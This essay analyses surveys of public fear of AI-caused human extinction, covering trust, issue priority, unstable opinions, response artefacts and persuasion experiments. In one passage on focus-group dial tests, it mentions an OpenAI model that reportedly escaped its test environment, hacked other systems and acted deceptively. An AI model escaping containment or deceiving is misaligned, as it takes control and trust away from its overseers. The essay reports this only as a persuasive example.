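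In *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) measured fear and two of these kinds of trust. They surveyed 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in the UK through online panels in November 2024. Respondents rated their trust in AI from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), averaging 3.41 in Japan and 2.48 in the UK. Respondents also rated the statement "AI scares me" and eight statements about AI's benefits and their own enthusiasm. The researchers averaged those eight ratings into an optimism score.

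The researchers then used regression to predict trust in AI. The table shows how much predicted trust changes when one answer rises by a point and the others stay the same. The model also controlled for age, sex, education, political views, household finances, willingness to take risks, and whether people felt they knew how AI could help them.

| One point more of … | Japan | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI | −0.10 | −0.16 |
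| Optimism about AI | +0.22 | +0.37 |
| Trust in government | +0.14 | +0.10 |
| Trust in university scientists | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Trust in other people | +0.11 | +0.09 |

People who are more afraid of AI tend to trust it slightly less. Predicted trust is about 0.6 points lower in Japan and 1.0 points lower in the UK for someone who gives the highest fear rating than for someone who isn't scared at all. Optimism is more strongly related to trust in both countries. The whole model explains 27% of the variance in trust in Japan and 38% in the UK.

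The table doesn't show whether people who trust the *government* are less afraid of AI, because the model predicts trust in AI and not fear. But we can work this out from a version of the model without optimism. When Pickering and colleagues added fear to that model, the British figure for trust in government fell from 0.136 to 0.118, and fear itself had a figure of −0.234. In a regression of this kind, the drop must equal fear's figure times *d*, the change in fear that goes with each extra point of trust in government:

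$$0.136-0.118=-0.234\times d,\qquad d\approx -0.08$$

On a seven-point scale, Britons who trust the government completely are only about half a point less scared of AI than otherwise similar Britons who don't trust it at all. In Japan the gap is about 0.3 points. Japanese people who trust university scientists are, if anything, slightly more scared of AI, by about 0.1 points for each point of trust.

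Trust in AI therefore has the clearest link to fear, while trust in government has only a weak one. But the statement "AI scares me" doesn't mention extinction. Trust in government could matter more for fear of extinction, since preventing it might require governments to act.

The study's models didn't include trust in AI companies, and other polls offer little evidence of how it relates to fear. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Over the same year, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%.

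These changes fit the idea that people who lose trust in companies come to see AI as more harmful, but the changes could also have a common cause, such as bad news about jobs. Gallup asked about businesses that use AI, which include banks and supermarkets as well as AI developers, and it didn't ask about extinction. Republicans were the political group most likely to trust businesses with AI, at 35%, yet in YouGov's spring survey they were about as concerned about extinction as Democrats.

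In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, about three quarters of Americans had little or no trust in AI leaders, and almost the same share were concerned about human survival. These similar percentages aren't evidence that distrust and concern are linked. With 74% in one group and 73% in the other, at least 47% of the sample must be in both, even if distrustful people are *less* likely to be concerned. Finding a link would require comparing the level of concern among people who trust AI leaders with the level among people who don't.

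Some distrust of AI may also come from a general distrust of institutions and have little to do with what AI companies have done. In a sample of 298 Americans, Stein and colleagues found that people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories had more negative attitudes to AI. Such people also tend to distrust institutions.

### People who fear AI and value it

A negative correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk means only that people who see more benefit than others tend to see less risk. Both groups may still see plenty of each, so the correlation doesn't divide the public into people who like AI and people who fear it. German participants rated 29 of the 71 statements as both useful and risky on average. Self-driving cars, for example, scored +22.3% for benefit and +36.1% for risk.

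In Japan, fear and optimism were almost unrelated. Among people who were alike on the other measures, each extra point of fear went with only about 0.05 points less optimism, compared with 0.20 in the UK (using the same calculation as for trust in government above). The average Japanese answers were slightly above the midpoint of 4 for both fear (4.48) and optimism (4.30). If answers roughly follow a bell curve, between a quarter and a third of the Japanese sample were both scared and optimistic.

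People can expect harm from AI and still trust it. In Japan, workers who expected AI to replace them trusted it slightly more than other workers did. Pickering and colleagues suggest that people in a country short of workers may see automation as a necessity.

Some people also held much larger hopes and fears together in the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025. In that poll, 60% thought AI was likely to help cure cancer and stop climate change, and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity. These shares add up to 113%, so at least 13% must have called both likely. If the two answers were unrelated, about 32% would have called both likely.

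Many people who expect catastrophe must also find chatbots helpful. In that poll, 53% of respondents called the destruction of humanity likely, and 85% of chatbot users found chatbots helpful. If these groups did not overlap, at most 15% of users could have called destruction likely. If half of the sample used chatbots, about 91% of non-users would then have had to call it likely to reach 53% overall. That is hard to believe, especially since YouGov found in 2023 that frequent users of AI tools were more concerned about extinction than people who never used them.

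People can fear AI and still reasonably use a chatbot. They fear a future system, not the chatbot that drafts their cover letters today, and giving up the chatbot would do almost nothing to prevent that system from being built. Similarly, people who worry about climate change still drive to work.

AI's risks and benefits may come from the same capabilities. An AI that can design new medicines may also be able to help design biological weapons. People who think AI will become extremely capable therefore have reason to expect more benefit and more risk, while those who think it is mostly hype have reason to expect little of either.

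### What this means for low answers

Some low answers to extinction questions probably come from liking AI or trusting the people who make it. The experiments with nuclear power and natural gas make this plausible, and the German survey shows that views of AI's risks and benefits are closely linked. But the correlations don't show whether the liking and trust came before the low answers. Someone who has concluded that extinction is very unlikely may enjoy AI more and trust its makers for that reason.

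Even if a warm feeling about AI caused someone's low answer, the answer could still be right. A traveller who thinks flying is safe because she loves holidays has a bad reason for a true belief. Likewise, someone who thinks AI will kill everyone because he dislikes AI-generated adverts may be right about the danger. Knowing why people gave an answer helps us judge how much their opinion adds to the evidence, which may be very little, but not how large the risk is.

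An experiment on AI itself could show how much people's liking for it affects their estimates of extinction risk. Researchers would give a random half of participants a text that describes AI discovering new medicines and doesn't mention danger, then ask everyone how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The text should lower readers' estimates if they judge by feeling, but raise them if they reason that an AI able to discover medicines must be very powerful.

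## Why people who expect catastrophe may not treat it as a priority

In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 25% said AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name AI as one of their top two political issues. The magazine *The Argument* ran the poll from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain, its director of political data, reported that 27% of all respondents called extinction from AI likely and 6% named AI as a top-two issue.

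Only about 2% of voters therefore did both. Subtraction gives the rest:

| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% (2 out of 27) of the voters who called extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% (4 out of 73) of everyone else. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect 1.6% of voters (0.27 × 0.06) to give both, which is close to the 2% who did.

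Because of rounding, the share of voters who both called extinction likely and gave AI priority could be from 1% to 3%. That is between 4% and 11% of the voters who called extinction likely. The poll therefore can't show whether they were more likely than other voters to give AI priority, but about nine in ten did not.

About two thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two issues didn't call extinction likely. They may have been thinking of jobs, data centres or their children's schooling. AI could therefore climb the list of political issues without more people fearing extinction.

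The poll's headline said that 25% of voters think AI could end humanity "and don't care". This overstates the data, because a voter who ranked AI third would be counted as not caring.

### How ranking questions produce low results

Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked 1,012 likely voters to choose the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. When each voter names two issues, the shares add up to 200%, so the average issue can get only 12.5%. If every voter chose the economy and the cost of living, AI would get 0%, however much they feared it.

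Far more people name AI when they can choose more issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October 2026, in which 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote. The economy got 85%, the cost of living 84%, health care 69% and the Iran war 64%. These five figures add up to 337%, so respondents picked more than three of the five on average.

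The format explains only part of the difference between 6% and 35%. AP-NORC surveyed adults, not only registered voters, and did so four months later, after the warnings of September 2026. But AI was far behind the economy in both polls, and someone who saw only the 6% result might conclude that almost nobody cares about AI.

People who think AI could well cause human extinction may also rank another threat higher. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. It estimated that 4% of the public would name AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. Yet 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, so at least 18% of the public held that view while naming something else as the most likely cause.

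In the YouGov poll that month, 46% of people were concerned about AI, which ranked it fifth of nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. The other poll that month put AI at 4%. In both polls, people worried more about nuclear war than about AI.

Two groups can rank AI the same among threats to humanity but fear it to very different degrees. Suppose everyone in one country gives nuclear war a 2% chance of ending humanity and AI a 1% chance, while everyone in another gives them 40% and 30%. Nobody in either country would name AI as the most likely cause of extinction. If people stopped worrying about nuclear war, AI could also rise to first place without anyone fearing it more.

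Which group looks more afraid of AI can depend on whether a survey also offers other threats. When YouGov let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction in August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. But when it asked about AI alone in spring 2026, Democrats were at least as concerned as Republicans. This is probably because 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. The six-point gap on AI could be due to chance, but Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in 2023, when an estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI.

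### Why the belief may not become a priority

The question's two-choice format explains AI's low share, but not why people who say extinction is likely choose other issues. Ruth, who votes based on prices, puts the chance of extinction at only 5%, and her choice would be harder to understand if she put it at 60%.

One possible reason is that extinction seems far away. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 9% of respondents thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, compared with 22% within 50 years. Someone who expects a disaster in 2070 may think it reasonable to vote based on this year's rent, although preventing the disaster might require laws long before then.

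Jain makes the related argument that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. The Argument's poll offers some support, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain's magazine describes as the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular before it happened, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans.

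People may also feel helpless. Rethink Priorities found that daily worry about AI was more strongly linked to expecting general harm from it than to expecting extinction. It suggested that people may feel they have more control over something like losing a job, and so think more about how they would adapt. It also gave a simpler explanation, that a question about general harm covers many more worries than one about extinction. More recently, Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) described "suspicion, mistrust and fatalism" about AI among Americans aged 18 to 34.

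According to the theories that Kieslich and colleagues draw on, helplessness adds to fear. But asking people to choose from a list of political issues encourages them to pick problems that politicians can do something about, so a terrified voter who thinks nothing can stop AI may leave it out.

Many voters who expect catastrophe probably give it a low priority partly because they have nearer troubles. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation has been the most important issue for four years. Some of these troubles may involve AI. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. A worker with this worry might choose "the economy" from a list of issues, and the poll would then record a fear about AI as one about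 the economy.

Another explanation is that the issue of AI doesn't help voters choose between the parties. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey that asked 3,554 US adults which party they agreed with on 12 issues. On AI, 51% agreed with neither, 23% with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. The next highest figure for "neither" was 33%, on the budget deficit. A September New York Times/Siena poll, described in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026), found that voters trusted the Republicans only slightly more than the Democrats to handle AI.

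Politicians may have little reason to offer voters a choice on AI. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI and data centres to be among voters' three most important issues. If candidates don't talk about AI because voters don't seem to care, and voters therefore don't think of it as an election issue, it could remain a low priority even while fear grows.

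However, survey answers suggest that the lack of a choice isn't the main reason. Daniller and colleagues also asked registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear candidates talk about. Voters who wanted a debate about AI could have said so here, but AI wasn't among the answers that at least 4% gave, while 29% named an economic issue.

The other result concerns climate change, on which the parties do offer a choice. In Daniller and colleagues' survey, 44% agreed with the Democrats on environment and climate policy, 30% with the Republicans and only 24% with neither. In April 2023, YouGov found that 52% of Americans were concerned about climate change ending the human race. Yet when Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters in June 2026 to name the most important political issue in their own words, 1% gave an answer about climate.

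The gap is similar for nuclear weapons. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 70% thought they were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In the Napolitan survey, answers about Iran, foreign policy and war together came to 22%, and many of those people were probably not thinking about human extinction. The surveys were three years apart and sampled slightly different populations, but those differences are much too small to explain the gaps. People seem to leave catastrophes in general off their list of political priorities, so explanations that apply only to AI can't be complete.

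Finally, some people who say they expect catastrophe may not believe it. They may tick "likely" when they mean "possible", or give a non-attitude, an answer made up on the spot. We wouldn't expect such an answer to affect which issues they care about. The weak link between the two answers in The Argument's poll fits this explanation, but it fits the others too.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

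A single poll that asks about likelihood and priority can't separate these explanations, because they all predict the same result. Pollsters could separate them with a few extra questions and some simple experiments.

| Explanation | What a pollster could do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in time | Ask people who call extinction likely when they expect it | Those who expect it within ten years give AI priority much more often than those who expect it in a century |
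| Helplessness | Tell a random half about a law that could reduce the risk | AI's priority rises in that half |
| Nearer troubles | Question the same people again after inflation falls | Those who call extinction likely move AI up their lists |
| No choice between parties | Ask people to choose between invented candidates who differ on AI and on prices | Those who call extinction likely often choose by AI policy |
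| A belief not really held | Ask the same people the same question a month later | Many no longer call extinction likely |

The first test would be easy to run because about 810 people in The Argument's poll called extinction likely, enough to compare those who expect it soon with those who expect it much later. Several explanations could be right, since one voter may expect extinction in 2100 while another expects it in 2030 but thinks voting is useless.

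Focus groups provide some evidence about what happens when the danger stops seeming theoretical. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of sessions in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a message.

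The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped from its isolated test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible.

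This suggests that a real event can persuade people that catastrophe is possible, as Jain would expect. It doesn't show that they would put AI ahead of prices when they vote. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including an acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the result.

### Support for safety rules among people who aren't worried

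Engagious found in its first round that participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The policies were government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress doesn't act, and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

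The summary of the tests doesn't say who paid for them. They were meant to find persuasive arguments for regulation, and Engagious rewrote the script when part of it failed to persuade. Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side but called its arguments weak. Stronger arguments might have lowered support. Focus groups are small and don't represent the public, so these results can't show what share of unworried Americans want such rules.

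Many polls on AI policy come from groups that want a particular result. In January 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* found that 55% of voters in closely contested Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, while 19% were more excited. An official of the AI Policy Network, which wants Congress to pass AI legislation, used the results to argue for it. Jain (2026) warns in *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling* that interest groups often write biased questions and withhold results they don't like. Polls from these groups may still be accurate, but the groups' interest in the results is a good reason to check whether other polls find the same thing.

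The Rethink Priorities poll of 2023 supports Engagious's finding. An estimated 70% of the public wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Since 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, at least 48% of the public wanted regulation without sharing that expectation. People who expected extinction tended to be more likely to support regulation, but the link wasn't robust. Expecting extinction was more clearly linked to support for a pause in some AI research, which 51% of the public favoured.

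More recent polls had similar results. In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 86% supported independent safety standards, so at least about half of the people who weren't concerned about human survival must have supported them. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted the government to write new AI regulations. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

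People have many reasons to want rules for AI even if they don't expect it to kill everyone. Engagious's participants heard about jobs, privacy and harm to children before catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. People can also support safety testing as a precaution, just as they want fire regulations without expecting their house to burn down. So a low figure on an extinction question is a poor guide to which policies people want.

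But people can want a policy without basing their vote on it. Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much an issue is on people's minds and affects their choices. A voter who supports safety standards but chooses candidates by their plans for the cost of living gives politicians little reason to pass those standards. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigns can change policy by raising an issue's salience, and cites research on civil rights, climate and guns. If that is right, AI's low rank may be better evidence of how hard politicians will work on safety rules than of whether the public wants them.

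## How firm and how precise the answers are

Some voters who called extinction from AI likely but left AI off their list of priorities may never have thought about the subject until a pollster raised it. The same is probably true of some who called extinction unlikely. Such answers are weak evidence of what people believed before the poll.

### Opinions made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse showed in the 1960s how common such answers can be. He studied the answers that the same group of Americans gave in interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews, about as many over two years as over four. If people had been gradually changing their minds, more of them would have switched over four years. Converse concluded that a minority held firm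 views and that most of the rest were answering more or less at random. He called their answers non-attitudes.

Another political scientist, Christopher Achen, objected in 1975 that vague questions cause much of this instability, because someone with a real opinion can still waver over what the question means. But people do sometimes give opinions they can't have held. George Bishop and colleagues reported in 1980 that about a third of the people they surveyed gave an opinion on a fictitious "Public Affairs Act".

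Many respondents may not have heard before the survey that AI could cause human extinction. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) counts people as aware if they put AI among their top three causes of human extinction. This misses anyone who knows about the danger but thinks three others are more likely. According to the post, few people have three other extinction threats in mind. That seems hasty, because nuclear war, climate change and pandemics all ranked above AI when YouGov offered a list. Still, even if the true share were double the post's 24%, about half the public would first hear of the idea from the pollster.

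*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023, part of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) project. According to Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 72% supported a global ban on "robot-human hybrids". The researchers hadn't defined the term, and the institute admits that it's unclear what people had in mind. Few respondents can have had a view on hybrids before they were asked, but they may have answered from a lasting unease about mixing people with machines. People can similarly answer a question about extinction from a general feeling about AI. Such an answer is more stable than a random guess, but it isn't a considered view about extinction.

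Random answers pull a yes-or-no result towards 50%. Suppose 40% of respondents have no opinion and choose at random, while 20% of the others say yes. The poll will show

$$0.6\times 20\%+0.4\times 50\%=32\%$$

so fear looks more common than it is among people with an opinion. If 70% of the others say yes, the poll will show 62%, and fear looks less common than it is. Not everyone without an opinion answers at random, however. Some probably say "unlikely" because most strange-sounding disasters never happen, and that lowers the figure.

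Random answers also average out, so a national total can stay the same while individuals change their answers. YouGov found 46% concerned in both of its April 2023 polls, but it questioned different people each time, so the match doesn't show that any individual would have given the same answer twice.

### Shortcuts

Even people who have an opinion may save effort by giving the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, calls this satisficing. On a screen, it favours options near the top, so it raises measured fear if "very likely" comes first and lowers it if "not at all likely" does. When a question asks people to pick the most likely causes of extinction, satisficing probably lowers the figure for AI, because nuclear war comes to mind more easily.

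In its June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities randomly put the agreeing answers first for some respondents and last for others, so that the order wouldn't favour one side overall. The poll also asked people both whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and whether they supported it. An estimated 12% of the public were neutral on the first question and 18% on the second, so at least 6% took a side on whether they agreed with the statement but not on whether they supported it. Agreeing and supporting differ slightly in meaning, but someone with a firm view would usually take a side on both.

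Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, raises measured fear on an item such as "AI will destroy humankind". AIMS gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Sentience Institute reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition instead. These shares add up to 108%, so if the same people answered both versions, at least 8% agreed with both. If different people answered them, about 8% or more would probably have agreed with both.

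AIMS also asked people about two statements on AI's dangers. 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and 57.2% agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". If the same people answered both, the smallest possible overlap is

$$47.9\%+57.2\%-100\%=5.1\%$$

The real overlap could be much larger. If the two answers were unrelated, about 27% of people would have agreed with both.

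Agreeing with both isn't strictly contradictory, though it is odd, because most arguments that AI will cause extinction depend on the assumption that people lose control of it. A government in full control of a powerful AI could use it to make a weapon that kills everyone. Humanity might also be *able* to control AI but fail to do so. Some respondents may have read "likely" as "possible".

There may also be no overlap. Pauketat and colleagues calculated each share only among people who had an opinion on that statement. If 5% of the sample had no opinion on extinction and a different 5% had none on control, the two shares would be 45.5% and 54.3% of the whole sample. Because these add up to just under 100%, it could be that nobody agreed with both statements.

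People who agree with everything could also explain the overlap. If they made up 8% of those who answered, then among everyone else 43.4% agreed about extinction, since (47.9 − 8)/92 = 0.434, and 53.5% agreed about control. Those shares total 96.9%, so everyone else could have answered consistently. They also suggest that people who agree with everything added four or five points to the extinction figure.

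Careless answers, such as those of Pew's bogus respondents, can have a similar effect. When a question asks for a percentage, people who type random numbers between 0 and 100 will average about 50. If 10% do this and the rest average 20%, the overall average rises to 23%. Attention checks remove some of these people. Rethink Priorities sampled 2,503 people in June 2023 and kept 2,407 after dropping those who didn't consent, didn't answer or failed the checks.

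Not offering a "don't know" option, as in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, raises the share on both sides. So does offering the option but excluding those answers from the calculation, as Pauketat and colleagues did. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 45% of Americans were concerned about extinction and 38% were not. Excluding people who were unsure would have raised the concerned share to 54%, a majority.

### Is the typical estimate 1%, 15% or 26%?

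Even when a survey asks for a percentage rather than an answer such as "somewhat likely", the typical answer depends on which average is used. In the Rethink Priorities poll of June 2023, the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 1%, the median was about 15% and the mean was 26%. About 13% of the public would have answered exactly zero.

These figures can all describe the same set of answers. Suppose ten people say

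0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 25, 50, 60 and 92.

The most common answer, or mode, is 1%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 15%. The mean is 26%, mainly because of the three highest answers. If the last person had said 62% instead of 92%, the mean would fall to 23%, but the mode and median would stay the same.

A writer can make fear look low by reporting the mode or high by reporting the mean. The median is the fairest of the three for describing what a person in the middle thinks, but it doesn't show how widely people disagree. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution and warns that people who give a probability may not understand what it implies.

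Answers to questions like this tend to be round numbers because few people have an exact figure in mind. Someone who thinks "very unlikely" may write 1%, and someone who thinks "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" may write 10%. If one poll reports 10% and another 12%, the difference could therefore come from which round numbers people happened to choose.

A reply of 50% is especially hard to interpret. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many people who give this answer mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. Those replies raise the average when most other people give low numbers. In the invented group above, removing the person who said 50% lowers the median from 15% to 10% and the mean from 26% to about 23%.

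People's answers in percentages also fit poorly with their answers in words. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked how likely AI was to cause extinction within 10 and 50 years, with answers in words. It later reported that an estimated 66% of the public considered this "not at all likely". In June, seven weeks after the first survey, it asked for percentages, and half the public gave extinction a 15% chance or more. If opinions hadn't changed, at least 16% of the public would have given both answers. The June question covered a longer period, to 2100, which may explain some of the mismatch. But many people evidently don't use a figure like 15% as a literal probability.

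### Very small probabilities

The way people enter a number can also change it. In AI Impacts' small, informal study *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range. The overall median was 11% and the mean was 24%, but people who used the buttons gave substantially lower answers. The buttons included "under 1%" and "1–5%", which may have reminded people that they could answer that low and made such answers seem respectable.

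A much larger effect appeared in a survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

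In the follow-up, the researchers also showed the graduates examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. These examples probably drew the answers towards tiny numbers. Asking for percentages may push answers up, since people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99. Someone who wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" might write 1% on one form and 1 in 10 million on the other. So the survey suggests that many of the graduates had no particular number in mind, and it doesn't show that 1 in 30 million is closer than 2% to what they believed.

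People can learn little about such numbers from experience. A weather forecaster who says there is a 30% chance of rain soon finds out how often it rains on such days. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the tournament, says there is very little research on whether people forecast rare events accurately. If researchers ask about events with a one-in-a-billion chance, almost certainly none will happen, and nobody will learn whether a forecast of 1% or one in a million was closer.

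When a member of the public gives extinction a 1% chance, we can take it to mean "very unlikely", but we can't safely infer how much risk they would accept, or that they fear extinction ten times as much as someone who answers 0.1%.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

A single talk shouldn't change a firm view much unless people hear something important and new. Kestin and Soares tested this by questioning their March 2026 Harvard audience again after the talk. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

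About 180 people came. Of these, 129 answered the questionnaire beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89. People chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median rose a whole band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. When nearly half of an audience is already above a boundary, a few people crossing it can move the median into the next band.

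Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The people who had heard least about the subject moved most.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
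| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Before the talk, familiarity wasn't significantly linked to the estimates. The newcomers gave about the same probabilities as people who had read a great deal, although they had heard few of the arguments. They may have relied on the book's title or on a general unease about AI. Most of them changed their answer within about an hour, which suggests that their first estimate wasn't a settled view. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance.

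Only 17% of the audience were very or completely confident in their estimate beforehand, rising to 28% afterwards. The middle band on the form was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which is an obvious choice for someone who doesn't know.

The effect of the arguments is uncertain for several reasons. No control group answered twice without hearing the talk, so some of the changes may be normal variation in how people answer the same question a second time. The form was anonymous, but people who had just spent an hour with the speaker may still have felt pressure to give a higher number. Soares was also one of the study's two researchers. And people who choose to attend an evening event about a book on extinction may be easier to persuade than others, so a talk to a random group of Americans might have had a smaller effect, or none.

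Someone whose first answer wasn't careless may still change it, and should after hearing a good argument that is new to them. But the change does mean that their first estimate was a poor guide to what they would think after considering the matter, whether they moved from 5% to 20% or from 60% to 30%.

### Experiments with arguments and headlines

Answers that change for no good reason are stronger evidence of weak opinions. AI Impacts showed each participant one of eleven short arguments and then asked for the probability again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The ten real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average.

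The eleventh argument was a control. AI Impacts presented the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was among the least effective at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument quite compelling (4 out of 5) and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. Some of the changes also came from the form, since people using a slider may not have been able to find their first number again.

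Whether people raised or lowered their estimates after reading the arguments may have depended on whether they also saw counterarguments. In its first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument, and of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. The first poll was small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But if a few lines of text can determine whether estimates rise or fall, a poll taken after a week of alarming news may not show what people will think a month later.

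Larger experiments found that headlines had a modest effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

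In the first experiment, the headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third, the rise was 0.25 points, about the same as if a quarter of the readers had moved up one step and the rest had not changed their ratings. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance given how many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

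The researchers asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, so a participant could give a higher rating just for thinking a catastrophe was possible. In the third experiment, they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years. Participants rated existential catastrophe as less likely than both AI's immediate harms and its benefits, whichever headlines they had read.

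Five headlines therefore didn't turn a mostly doubtful public into a frightened one. People consistently rated existential catastrophe below job losses and misinformation, which is some evidence that the low ratings aren't pure guesswork. But they might have done so simply because they had seen misinformation and had never seen an extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* lists reluctance to think about death among the barriers that keep the public from engaging with warnings of extinction, so some people may give the same low answer in every poll without having considered the question.

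## Whether low fear is an accurate judgement of the risk

The weaknesses of survey answers don't show that the public has misjudged the danger, because a careless answer can still be correct. To find out whether the public is wrong, researchers would have to compare the answers with the actual risk, which nobody can measure.

### Why nobody can check the answers directly

Calibration is how closely the probabilities people state match how often such events happen. Suppose a surgeon tells each of 200 patients that they have a 10% chance of complications. The surgeon is well calibrated if about 20 of them have complications, and far too optimistic if 60 do. One patient's outcome couldn't show how well calibrated the surgeon is, because a patient with a 10% chance of complications could have them or not.

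Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts afterwards. Survival would also be weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 30%. Their forecasts imply a 99% and a 70% chance of survival, respectively. Survival would therefore favour the lower estimate by only 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. Someone who had found the two estimates equally believable would then be 59% confident in the lower one.

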